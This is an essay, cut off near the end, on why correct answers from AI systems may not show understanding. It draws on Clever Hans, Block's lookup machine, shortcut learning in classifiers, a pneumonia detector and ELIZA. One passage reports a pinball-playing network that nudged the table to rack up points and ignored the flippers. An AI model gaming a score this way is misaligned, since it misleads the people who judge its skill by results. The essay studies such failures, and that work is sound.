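# The Case for Caution in Inferring Understanding from an AI's Correct Answers

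## What correct answers can show about understanding

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text that can answer questions and carry out tasks in words. People judge such systems mostly by their answers. A user tries a few questions from a field they know, and a developer runs a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The case for caution holds that right answers often don't justify the natural conclusion that the system understands the subject, because a system can reach them in ways that stop working once the questions change.

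Nobody in this debate needs to deny that machines can do hard things. LLMs beat the average human score on many benchmarks, as Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes. The dispute is over what a given set of correct answers entitles anyone to expect next. Laid out in steps, the usual reasoning runs:

1. The system answered these questions correctly.
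2. So it understands the subject.
3. So it will be right on other questions about the subject.

Correct answers can be observed, but understanding has to be inferred from them. People usually want to forecast how the system will perform on other tasks. Kearns points out that users and policymakers care little about the score on any particular mathematics benchmark. They want to know whether the system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. Unless we can infer understanding, correct answers support forecasts only about questions very similar to those already asked.

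### Performance and competence

Linguists describe the gap between steps 1 and 2 using Chomsky's (1965) distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gave that example and applied the distinction to machines. Firestone was mainly interested in failures that hide an ability. For example, infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. The case that matters for correct answers is the opposite one, in which a human and a machine perform alike for different underlying reasons. Firestone treated that case as familiar and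 gave it only one sentence.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses both a student who succeeds without competence by cheating and one who has competence but fails because of panic. The paper defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and avoids the term "knowledge" because it might seem to fit only humans. Here, competence means the general ability that a test is meant to measure, and performance means what observers see the system do, such as its score.

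*Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin in which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and its success would not be a coincidence. Memorised answers fail the second requirement, however many of them are correct.

A deeper problem than cheating is that no finite set of correct answers singles out one rule. Suppose a test asks a system to double 1, 2 and 3, and it answers 2, 4 and 6. The rule 2x fits these answers, but so does 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at every number on the test. At 4 the second rule gives 14, so a fourth question would eliminate it. But multiplying the added product by (x − 4) gives another rule that fits all four answers, and the same method works for a test of any finite length. A teacher would dismiss such rules as explanations of a pupil's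 answers, but only because of what teachers know about pupils, since the rules fit the answers as well as 2x does.

With LLMs, the rival rules are less exotic. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that researchers proposed in 2011, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get it removed in one sentence and repaired in the other. The system must say what "it" refers to. Ananya explains in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (2024) that a model could answer without any common sense, because text about repairing roofs is far more common than text about repairing trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked this in 2021 by scrambling the sentences into nonsense and giving them to RoBERTa, a model that had scored above 80 percent on the originals in some cases.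 It still picked the answer counted as correct at least 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give no more than 50. Word associations therefore account for part of the score, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the rest came from anything better.

A cue or rule of this kind, which yields right answers on the test but is not what the test was meant to measure, is called a shortcut. A shortcut can produce correct working as well as a correct choice between two options. Nouha Dziri and colleagues, whose work Ananya also describes, trained GPT-3, now a very old model, on multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on problems it had seen in training but did poorly on new ones. The researchers also examined the intermediate steps of the models they tested and found right products that followed from wrong carries and sums.

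### Block's lookup machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, presents an extreme case of the gap between answers and understanding. Block was criticizing the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. He first revised the idea behind the test so that it no longer depended on how gullible the judge was, defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that would have this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

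In Block's thought experiment, the test lasts one hour. The number of strings of sentences that a person can type in that time is enormous but finite. A team of programmers goes through them all and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining what a particular person would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up. Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster." Its replies are all sensible because the programmers thought of them in advance.

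The obvious objection is that the machine would be impossibly large. By the paper's rough figures, with 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences to the hour, it would need 10^1500 strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the example only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes a claim of that sort. The reply seems right as far as it goes. Correct behaviour does not logically guarantee understanding, even when it covers every question that could come up in the time allowed. Some philosophers dispute even this. Hanoch Ben-Yami argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it is not intelligent, and that its inner workings are not what matters.

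Behaviour is still evidence of understanding. Block grants that people normally find out whether something is intelligent by looking at what goes in and what comes out, but adds that this can mislead, as when a man plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The objection that a lookup machine would be too large to build doesn't refute the claim that one is logically possible, but it does support treating behaviour as evidence. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, calculated how much information physical space can hold and transmit. His summary, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reports that a machine that only looked up memorised replies could pass a Turing Test of a few seconds at most. Anyone who has talked with a system for an hour can therefore rule out pure lookup, which is one reason to let behaviour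 count when the question is whether a model has a dangerous ability. Memorising becomes impractical long before it reaches physical limits. Dziri's team estimated that covering five-digit by five-digit multiplication in GPT-3's training would take about 8.1 billion examples and cost over $12 million.

The serious rival to understanding, however, is a hybrid system rather than pure lookup. Block himself suggested one, with a modest store of replies and a set of conversational tricks for everything else. Shieber's limit on memorising does not rule out a system that remembers some answers and gets many others from cues that usually work, because such a system can be small. Whether a given LLM works this way on a given subject is an empirical question that arguments about possible machines cannot settle.

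### The inference in probabilities

If correct answers are evidence short of proof, one can ask how strong they are. Take a system that uses either the general rule for a subject or a shortcut, and suppose that before any test the two are equally likely, so that the probability of the general rule is 0.5. The numbers here are invented to show the mechanism. A system with the general rule passes the exam with probability 0.95, allowing for slips. A system with the shortcut passes with probability 0.80, because most of the questions contain the cue. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system which passed has the general rule is

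(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54.

The pass has moved the estimate from 0.50 to 0.54. Now change the questions so that the cue no longer points to the right answer, and a system with the shortcut passes with probability only 0.10:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90.

The system did equally well on both exams, but a system without the general rule would have been much less likely to pass the altered one. The score alone doesn't show this difference. How strongly a pass suggests that a system has the rule depends on the ratio between the pass rates of systems with and without it, which is about 1.2 for the ordinary exam and 9.5 for the altered one. This ratio can be close to 1 even for an exam that people find very hard.

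For someone deciding whether to rely on the system, the forecast is worse than the 0.54 suggests. Before any testing, the system had a 52.5 percent chance of passing the altered exam, and a pass on the ordinary exam raises that only to about 56 percent. More passes on ordinary exams would add little, because a shortcut that worked on the first exam will very likely work on later ones that contain the same cue. Even if each exam were an independent trial, it would take about thirteen passes to carry as much weight as one pass on the altered exam.

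An altered-question test changes or removes part of a question to see whether the answers change as they should. The change may add a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested, so failures are harder to interpret than passes. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles in which LLMs did worse once researchers had shuffled the alphabet. One side took this as a sign that the models could not reason by analogy. The other replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which those models did badly. In the example above, failing the altered exam cuts the probability that the system has the general rule to about 0.05. If a system with the rule would pass the altered exam only 60 percent of the time, a failure cuts that probability only to about 0.31.

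The same calculation explains why the inference seems safe with people. Suppose the probability that a human candidate relies on the general rule starts at 0.95, because few people can pass an examination in a subject any other way. Passing the ordinary exam raises that only to 0.96, so nearly all the confidence comes from what we assumed beforehand. People seem to make such judgements well about other people. Mercier and co-authors (2026) report that participants accurately predicted how another individual would do at arithmetic, in a way consistent with a rational Bayesian model.

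The starting point is much less certain for an LLM. The blog post *Performance and Competence* recounts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the way people generalise from performance to competence in humans cannot carry over to machines at all. This is too strong as a rule, since the altered exam in the example gives evidence of understanding whoever sits it, but it is fair as a warning against applying assumptions about people to machines. A short exam can test a person because people who misunderstand a subject tend to do so in familiar ways. Mancoridis and colleagues examined this assumption for LLMs in 2025.

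### Senses of "understanding"

Some of the disagreement over whether LLMs understand is about what "understanding" means. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split roughly evenly on whether text alone could ever give a model some real understanding of language. The two groups did not necessarily disagree about what the models could do. The word "understanding" is used for at least four different things.

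Millière and Rathkopf judge a system competent if it has a robust strategy that extends to new cases, whether or not humans use that strategy. A system that follows a general algorithm for addition would be competent at it, even if no human has ever followed that algorithm, but a system that relies on a giant table of memorised sums would not. Block said that a machine that only looks up stored replies has the intelligence of a toaster, but he agreed that an unfamiliar mechanism does not rule out intelligence. He imagined Martians who think by quite different processes and called it chauvinism to deny them intelligence for that reason.

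*An internal model.* The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads so they can try out alternatives before acting. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of this idea for LLMs. In the weak version, researchers can work out the state of the world from the system's internal activity. The strong version also requires that the internal model be coherent as a whole, that the system use it to produce answers, and that it help the system generalise to new situations.

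Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They imagine an octopus that taps the cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and begins to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, it cannot help because it has never had access to the things the words refer to. Critics answer that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text contains, or that speakers can refer to things they have never perceived, such as the Andromeda galaxy, because they belong to a community that uses the words.

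The usual reference for understanding as conscious comprehension is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives fluent answers to questions without understanding any of them. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning. But much of the story's appeal comes from imagining oneself in the room and noticing that nothing makes sense, so it is also useful to people who think that understanding has to be experienced.

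The case for caution depends only on whether a system generalises reliably. It treats understanding as a grasp of a problem's structure that yields right answers across the whole range of problems the concept covers. A system could have that grasp with no experience and no contact with the world beyond text. An internal model in the strong sense would be good evidence of it, and researchers could look for such a model directly. Grounding matters to the extent that its absence affects answers, as it does in the bear example. People who disagree about whether Searle was right about machines can still agree on whether a model that passed a chemistry exam will answer next week's chemistry questions correctly.

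### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to test for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. They call the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure its construct validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sets out three accounts of what establishes this validity. On the oldest, by Cronbach and Meehl in 1955, an ability such as reasoning gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities and to observable tasks, and scores on a valid test should correlate with other scores as those relations predict. Messick and Kane ask whether evidence supports the conclusions that people draw from a score. Borsboom requires that the ability really exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben favours the first account for LLMs, but the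 case for caution fits the second best, because it concerns a conclusion that people draw from correct answers. Freiesleben also argues that benchmark names can mislead people. When they hear that a model has "reasoning", they assume what they would assume of a person who reasons well, including related abilities that no one tested.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed an LLM benchmark. They were drawn from 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, an LLM screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445. Of these, 53.4 percent, or about 238, presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. About 144 (32.4 percent) included a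 comparison with a human baseline, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The 53.4 percent figure is generous, since the reviewers counted authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The coding also involved judgement. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and most articles had a single main reviewer. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

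More than a quarter of the benchmarks drew at least some of their questions from whatever material was convenient, and Bean and colleagues show how this can invalidate step 3 of the inference. AIME is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on them would not predict how a model does when the numbers are large. The reviewers also examined GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and judged it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics but less clearly valid as a measure of logical reasoning. Even for grade-school mathematics, models scored significantly lower when researchers wrote a new set of similar problems, probably because the original problems were in the models' training data.

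## Clever Hans and image classifiers that used the wrong cue

The best-known example of a shortcut is a horse named Hans. In 1904 his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed him to visitors in a Berlin courtyard, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping his forefoot, or by moving his head for answers such as "yes" and "left". Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He gave the factors of 28, worked out dates, and spelled words by tapping the row and place of each letter on a chart. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14, according to *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst's account of the experiments that explained how the horse answered.

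Several facts made a circus trick unlikely, though many people suspected one. Von Osten had turned down a vaudeville company that offered him at least 30,000 marks a month. He had taught Hans for four years with wooden pins and a counting frame, much as one would teach a child. Hans also answered other people when von Osten was away. A zoologist named Schillings came to the courtyard as a sceptic and soon got correct answers from Hans too.

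### What the commission checked

Thirteen men examined Hans on 11 and 12 September 1904 to learn whether the questioner was deliberately helping the horse. They included a circus manager, the director of the zoo and Carl Stumpf, head of the Psychological Institute at the University of Berlin. Several men each watched one part of von Osten's body, while the circus manager, who knew how trainers signal to animals, watched his behaviour as a whole. Nobody saw a signal. The group reported that there were no tricks, and that it had also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". It recommended further investigation and did not claim that Hans could think, but many people took the report to mean that he could.

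The commission missed the explanation partly because of what its members believed about horses. Stumpf later admitted he had not expected a horse to see movements that escaped a circus manager, since experts had told him horses have poor sight. The group did try questions whose answers the questioner did not know, but it ran the most important of these tests loosely. Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten then came back and asked for a calculation with that number. In five trials, Hans mostly tapped the original number instead of the result. Other people present knew the number, and Pfungst thought Hans might have been responding to one of them.

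### Pfungst's controls

Pfungst worked with Stumpf and ran the experiments that autumn, mostly inside a tent in the courtyard. He befriended the horse until it answered him as readily as it answered its owner. He reasoned that a horse able to calculate would not need anyone nearby to know the answer, so he held up numerals that only Hans could see. He alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the numeral, so that nobody could blame the failures on tiredness or a bad mood. Hans tapped 14 when von Osten asked about an 8 he had not seen, but tapped 8 once von Osten knew the number. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum.

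| Task | Right answers with the cue available | Right answers with the cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals (questioner knew or did not know) | 41 of 42 | 4 of 49 |
| Finding a written word (knew or did not know) | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers (knew or did not know) | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls (knew or did not know) | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Tapping a requested number in large blinders (questioner in view or out of view) | 50 of 56 | 2 of 35 |

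Keeping only the questioner ignorant of the answer was not enough to rule out cues from other people. In 14 trials, Hans had to give the weekday of a date when the questioner had not worked it out, and he got four right. His keeper was standing nearby and, by his own account, knew those four weekdays. When Pfungst chose dates further away, neither the keeper nor Hans could give the correct weekday.

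These trials showed that Hans needed someone present who knew the answer. Von Osten's explanation was that the horse sensed when a questioner was ignorant and lost respect for him. His theory and the theory of a hidden cue both predicted failure in these trials, but they predicted different results when Hans wore blinders and a questioner who knew the answer stood where Hans could hear him but not see him. If Hans only needed a questioner he respected, he should have done well, yet he got 2 of 35 right. When the questioner stepped into view, Hans got 50 of 56 right with the blinders still on, so discomfort was not the reason for the failures.

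Pfungst classed another 11 trials as undecided because Hans struggled so hard to see the questioner that he may have succeeded. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, 39 of 108 trials were undecided, and Hans was right in 72 percent of them. Von Osten had counted such trials as ones in which the horse could not see, which made it seem that Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

Pfungst also varied the distance between Hans and the questioner, which was normally less than half a metre. Hans stayed accurate up to three and a half metres. Between four and four and a half metres he got a third of the answers right, and beyond that he got none right. Von Osten, who asked most of the questions in these 70 trials, believed they tested the horse's hearing. Hans would not lose an ability to do arithmetic at five metres, but he would find it harder to see a questioner's small movements.

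### The cue and why nobody noticed it

Pfungst found the movement by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, von Osten's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements, but von Osten's were the smallest. In a calculation about the horse's eyesight, Pfungst used a head rise of a fifth of a millimetre as an example, and not an extreme one.

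Pfungst tried to confirm the order of events with stopwatches, with one observer timing the questioner's head and another the horse's hoof. When Pfungst or Schillings was the questioner, the head nearly always moved first. The results for von Osten were much less clear. More than half the trials came out in the expected order in only three of six series, and in Stumpf's first eight trials the hoof seemed to move first every time. Pfungst attributed this to lack of practice in spotting so slight a movement, and the later series did give better results.

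By making the head movements on purpose, Pfungst got much stronger evidence that Hans was responding to them. When Pfungst lowered his head slightly while keeping his body upright, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials. When Pfungst asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times instead of 7. Pfungst ran 26 trials of this kind, with similar results.

Von Osten gave the signal unintentionally and did not know about it. A person waiting for the right number grows tense as the taps approach it, then relaxes and raises their head when it comes. Pfungst had also been giving Hans this signal without knowing it, and noticed only after he saw von Osten do it. He then took the horse's part in the laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people concentrated on numbers. All but two made the movement, and none of them worked out what he was watching for.

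Pfungst also reconstructed how the signal had become so small. Early on, Hans got bread or carrots whenever he happened to stop at the jerk. As Hans succeeded more often, von Osten became less tense and the jerk shrank. Von Osten might have discovered the truth by asking Hans something he had never taught him, such as the logarithm of 1000, because Hans would have answered that too. But he kept strictly to his course of lessons and blamed Hans's mistakes on stubbornness.

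Pfungst found seven reports that seem to count against his account, because Hans was right when the questioner was wrong. Count Castell, a member of the commission, for example, asked for the date believing it was the seventh, and Hans correctly tapped eight. Pfungst argued that a questioner who concentrates poorly often moves a tap or two late, and so sometimes gets the right answer by accident. He thought this explained four of the seven cases and found the records of the other three not detailed enough to judge. The explanation came after the fact, but seven cases are very few compared with the many wrong answers, and Hans had failed almost completely whenever Pfungst removed the cue.

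### The method, and Hans's real skill

Pfungst's trials worked like the altered exam in the earlier example, because a horse without the ability was unlikely to pass them. Designing such a test for any system means identifying another way it could be producing right answers, then finding a situation where that method would lead to different answers. With two whispered numbers, a horse that could add should have done about as well as Hans did when the questioner knew the sum, while a horse that watched heads should have been right only by luck. Researchers later applied the same idea to Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices, by removing the instructions from its questions.

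Identifying the right alternative explanation is often harder than testing it. Before Pfungst, people had proposed that Clever Hans got his answers from von Osten's hat, the questioner's smell or thought-waves from the human brain. A test that rules out signals from the hat doesn't rule out any other cue.

One can object that Hans did have a remarkable ability. He read people better than the thirteen observers did, and Pfungst concluded that he saw movements far better than the average person. Count Lehndorff, a leading horse expert, wrote that nobody would previously have believed a horse could do this. On this view, Hans was clever, and his admirers were only mistaken about which ability he had.

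The people who dismissed Hans as a fraud's tool underestimated his skill at reading people, but that skill justifies very different expectations from an ability to do arithmetic. Unlike a horse that could add, Hans could not have checked a bill that nobody had added up, because he could only give a number that somebody in view already had in mind, even if it was wrong. Stumpf's experience also shows that underestimating one ability can accompany overestimating another. Because he underestimated the horse's eyesight, he was slower to find the explanation that did not involve arithmetic.

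### A source tag on horse photographs

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that machine learning researchers use "Clever Hans" for a model that relies on shortcuts in its training data. The survey describes the horse's cue as facial expressions, but Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back on Hans and still get an answer, because the cue was the movement of the questioner's head.

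A famous example from image classification also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two systems that label what photographs show. One was a neural network, and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both did very well on the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs.

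The researchers then asked which parts of each photograph had led to the label. Their method works backwards from the score a system gives a label, dividing that score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the whole. For certain horse photographs, the neural network's score came mainly from the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector system's came mainly from the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the tag was a useful cue in both.

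This gave the researchers a rival explanation, which they tested by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector system's "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector system's answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers could produce a wrong answer by supplying the cue, as Pfungst had done with the fourteen taps.

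The neural network had its own shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of other photographs, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. When they sorted the pixel maps into groups by computer, they found that the network was using these borders, which people checking the maps by hand had missed. A system that passes a check for one shortcut on one kind of picture may still rely on a different shortcut on another kind.

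Lapuschkin and colleagues also describe a network that scored better than humans at a pinball video game. It ignored the flippers and nudged the table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch. People could easily mistake its skill at scoring in that program for skill at physical pinball, where a few strong nudges would end the turn.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

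A shortcut matters more when doctors rely on a model's answers. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. The X-ray reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent of those from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on X-rays from other patients.

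They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

Recognising the hospital would have been enough for a good score at the training hospitals. About 91 percent of their pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of their other images came from the NIH. Take one image of each kind at random. With probability 0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 0.73, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so a rule that always ranks Mount Sinai higher gets the pair right. With probability of about 0.25, both come from the same hospital and the rule has to guess. That gives

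0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule, which never looks at the lungs.

This rule is useless within a single hospital. The network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its result within either training hospital. The network had some real ability to detect pneumonia and probably lost little of it in Indiana. The AUC of 0.931 overstated that ability because it also reflected how well the network could tell the hospitals apart.

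When the researchers set the network to catch at least 95 percent of pneumonia cases, it raised a false alarm on 29 percent of the images without pneumonia from the two training hospitals combined and on 77 percent of those from Indiana.

A second network, trained only to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source. Cropping the corners therefore would not have removed the cue, whereas cutting out a source tag did remove it from the horse images.

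The pneumonia detector could have ignored the hospital even though it was visible in the images, so the researchers varied how much knowing the hospital would help. They built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, always with 5 percent pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9 percent and the NIH 0.1 percent, making the hospital a strong cue, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The detector may have learned less about lungs when an easier cue was available, though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, too few to measure the fall precisely.

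Accuracy sometimes holds up at a new hospital. Networks trained at Mount Sinai alone or at the NIH alone did about as well in Indiana as on their own hospital's patients, although each did worse at the other's hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 classifier whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a longer period. Such a drop does not necessarily reveal a shortcut, because a change in the patients or the disease could also lower accuracy. To find a shortcut, researchers have to vary the suspected cue itself, as Zech and colleagues did with the rates of pneumonia.

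A shortcut can also work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to look for the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network might do well on past X-rays from any of them. In an emergency department, it could then miss patients who still need the diagnosis because they have a collapsed lung but no tube yet.

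## How people judge understanding, from ELIZA to chatbots

People credited Hans with arithmetic because he tapped out the right answers. They also credited ELIZA, a computer program from the 1960s, with understanding, though it answered almost no questions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program and explained how it worked in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966). A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to the computer, and the program typed a reply. The replies came from a script, a list of rules that people could edit without changing the program itself.

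The script Weizenbaum published made ELIZA sound roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. He chose a therapist because a therapist is free to appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

### How ELIZA produced a reply

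The script listed keywords, and each keyword had its own rules. A decomposition rule is a pattern that splits the user's sentence into pieces, and a reassembly rule builds a reply out of those pieces. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." With the script that Weizenbaum printed, the program handles this sentence as follows:

1. It reads from left to right and reaches the comma before it has found a keyword, so it deletes "Well".
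2. It finds the keyword "my" and replaces it with "your". It also replaces "me" with "you", which gives "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. It tries the first decomposition rule for "my", which needs a family word such as "mother" somewhere after "your". "Boyfriend" is not on the script's list of family words, so the rule fails.
4. It tries the second rule, (0 YOUR 0), in which 0 stands for any number of words, including none. This splits the sentence into an empty first piece, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".
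5. It applies the first reassembly rule, (YOUR 3), which means "your" followed by the third piece, and prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE".

ELIZA would follow the same steps whatever a boyfriend was. When the user later mentions her mother and father, the family rule does apply. It has four reassembly rules, which ELIZA uses in rotation. Its four replies about her family, spread over the rest of the conversation, use those rules in the order the script lists them.

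The most impressive reply, which reads like a therapist's insight, comes at the end. The user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. Whenever "my" was the most important keyword in a sentence, the program also made a second reply and stored it. When a later sentence had no keyword, as with "Bullies", it could print the oldest stored reply, which was the one about the boyfriend.

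### What users made of it, and what Weizenbaum concluded

Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) he added a story about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room.

He thought this showed how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. The evidence is weak, because a person typing something personal may want her employer out of the room whatever she thinks of the machine. He also gave no figures for the other users, and their instructions helped the program. They had to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend to be talking to one, and never leave that role. When they left it, the replies quickly got worse.

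His explanation of the illusion is more useful than the anecdotes. A speaker assumes that the other party has knowledge, insight and reasons for what they say, and keeps assuming it as long as the replies can be made to fit. An odd reply may even improve the speaker's opinion of the other party, because the speaker invents a cleverer reason for it. The speaker decides that the other party is not so smart only when these excuses become too many or contradict each other. A user who reasons like this can see a lot of contrary evidence without changing their mind.

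Weizenbaum left open the possibility that machines could understand. He thought all understanding, including between people, was relative to a purpose. He objected that ELIZA's therapist script kept conversations going by hiding its misunderstandings, and he wanted programs that revealed them. When asked for the area of a ball, a later version of ELIZA first checked whether to treat the ball as a circle or a sphere. He was willing to say that this version had understood what it was told. In the 1966 paper, as quoted by Confluence, a New York University site, he wrote that what matters is the ability "to draw valid conclusions from what he is being told", not the ability to continue a conversation.

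He also expected the magic to vanish once people saw the rules and thought "I could have written that". The manual for a home-computer version, *ELIZA* (Bilofsky, 1981), advised buyers to play with the program before reading how it worked, in case they enjoyed it less afterwards. But a simple mechanism doesn't prove that understanding is missing, because any mechanism looks less magical once it is explained. The rules count against ELIZA because they show what it would get wrong. If a user said that her mother was older than her father, ELIZA would ask to hear more about her family, but nothing in the script would let it work out which parent was younger.

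The *ELIZA effect* is the tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than its workings justify. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularized the term in the 1990s. The effect is a form of overattribution, crediting a system with an ability it lacks.

ELIZA still fools some people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time. Judges picked ELIZA as the person 23 percent of the time and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 21 percent. They picked a newer model, GPT-4.5, 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang, but 36 percent without that persona.

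Being taken for a person is a poor guide to ability, since GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA. The persona doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person without giving the model any new knowledge. The ELIZA effect also doesn't explain all of ELIZA's successes. In an earlier study by the same researchers, some judges took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too uncooperative to be a modern chatbot.

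### Guessing the next answer from the last one

Most people who use a chatbot know that it is one, but they still have to decide what to trust it with after seeing a few of its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people do this the *human generalization function*. It takes a question that someone has seen a model answer, along with the model's answer, and returns that person's belief about whether the model will get another question right.

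To measure it, the researchers asked people how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how an LLM had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, which covered school subjects, law, business and logic puzzles.

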